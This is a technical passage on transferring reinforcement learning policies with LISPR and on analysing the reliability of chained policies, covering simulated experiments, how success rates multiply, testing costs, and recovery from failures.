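The grid of rooms was mainly an illustration. Graves and colleagues transferred a policy from a two-room world to a four-room world using a simple map between coordinates, and the agent learned $G$ and the recovery option from scratch. They expected little improvement because ordinary learning already solves this task quickly.

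The second task was to push a box onto a goal square. Learning this took about 100,000 steps in a single small room and more than a million in a larger one. Reusing the policy from the small room made learning in the larger room noticeably faster.

In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a destination among two or three pedestrians who never gave way to it. Reaching the destination earned 1 and a collision cost 1. The source policy was a rule that drove straight towards the destination and ignored the pedestrians. It succeeded 67% of the time and collided 33% of the time, for an average return of 0.094. (Without discounting, these rates would give a return of 0.34, so the discount probably explains most of the difference.)

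With this poor source policy, LISPR found a good solution within 100,000 updates of its networks, while the same learning algorithm took about a million on its own. But most of this advantage seems to have come from exploration. Driving towards the destination soon gives the learner examples of success, which random movements rarely do. When Graves and colleagues switched to another algorithm and carefully tuned its random movements, that algorithm learned almost as fast without the source policy. LISPR was still more consistent, as all ten of its training runs reached a good solution, whereas some runs without it ended with a robot that stood still. LISPR's advantage was also small when the task had intermediate rewards.

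Graves and colleagues also moved neural network policies for a simulated two-legged walker from flat ground to a course with pits, stairs and obstacles. LISPR did better than starting the new network from the old one's weights, which gave only a very small improvement with one of the two learning algorithms. They suggest that the obstacles gave the old network unfamiliar sensor readings, so its internal features were a poor basis for further learning. LISPR could still run the old policy on stretches where that policy worked. Recovery and student options performed about equally well.

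In a moon-landing game, Graves and colleagues deliberately limited the source policy by making a good hand-written controller fire the main engine at full power whenever the lander was too far to the left or right. Learning with LISPR at a fixed threshold of 0.2 was slightly faster and more consistent than learning from scratch, though they averaged only three runs.

These results, all from simulations, mostly measure how fast the combination learned. They don't show how accurately $L$ matched the states from which the source policy worked.

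### How a chain fails

A chain succeeds only if every policy in it does, so the policies' success rates multiply. A chain of five policies that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds 59% of the time.

| Links | Chain's success if each link has 0.9 | Needed per link for a chain of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.949 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.995 |

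Testing each link separately takes many more runs than testing the whole chain. Showing with 95% confidence that one link succeeds at least 97.9% of the time takes 143 runs without a failure, and a chain of five needs this for every link. Showing with the same confidence that the whole chain succeeds at least 90% of the time takes 29 full runs without a failure. Separate tests are still useful for finding which link is weak.

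Each success rate in the product must be measured from the states where the previous policy stops, and it can be well below the average over the competence region. A lower rate is likely after a recovery policy, because it stops as soon as it enters the region, and success rates are often lowest near the region's edge.

The reward for entering the region affects which entrance the recovery policy learns to use. Suppose the first policy has a success rate of 0.9 from the nearest entrance and 0.99 from another entrance one step further away. If every entrance earns the same reward, as in skill chaining, the recovery policy gains nothing by going further. If the reward is the success rate from the entrance and the discount factor is 0.99, the further entrance is worth $0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.98$ and the nearer one 0.9, so the policy learns to take the extra step.

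Training a recovery policy can also make errors in the evaluation more harmful. Suppose the success predictor wrongly gives cell 7 a rate of 1. A recovery policy for cells 8 to 10 then learns to stop at cell 7, because that is closer than d2. It hands over to the old policy at the one cell where the estimate is wrong, and half of the runs fail. Running both policies together would soon reveal the error, and the failures could be used to correct the predictor before anyone trains another link.

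Some hand-overs fail because the region's definition leaves out a variable. A walking robot may arrive at the right place too fast for the next policy to stop it, and a robot arm may arrive holding an object the wrong way round. If the definition includes only positions, both hand-overs will look correct.

A chain of policies can also get stuck in a loop. Burridge and colleagues ruled this out by requiring each controller to keep the ball within its own domain, but they note that errors in the model can still cause loops. Learned regions usually lack this guarantee, so the old policy may leave its region, the recovery policy may bring the system back, and the two may repeat this until time runs out.

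Returning is helpful if the next attempt has a fair chance of success, as it did with the ball. Suppose each attempt at a link succeeds with probability $q$, and a fraction $r$ of the failed attempts leave the system where it can try again. The link eventually succeeds with probability

$$\frac{q}{1-(1-q)\,r}$$

With $q = 0.8$ and $r = 0.9$, each link succeeds with probability 0.976. A chain of five such links succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 33% if every failure is final. Making failures recoverable can therefore help more than making each attempt slightly more reliable, provided there is enough time for the extra attempts.

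If engineers retrain a policy in the middle of a chain, it may stop in different states, so they have to test the next policy from those states. The retrained policy may also work from different starting states, so the previous policy may now lead to states where the retrained one fails.

Recorded data can reduce the number of new runs this takes. LISPR's main policy chooses between the source policy and the new policy from the current state alone, so once training has ended, fitted Q-evaluation can evaluate the combination like any other policy. In skill chaining, an option keeps control until it reaches its goal or runs out of time, so evaluating the chain requires Deng and Hanna's version of fitted Q-evaluation. In both cases, the data must include the states where one policy takes over from another and the actions that the next policy takes there.
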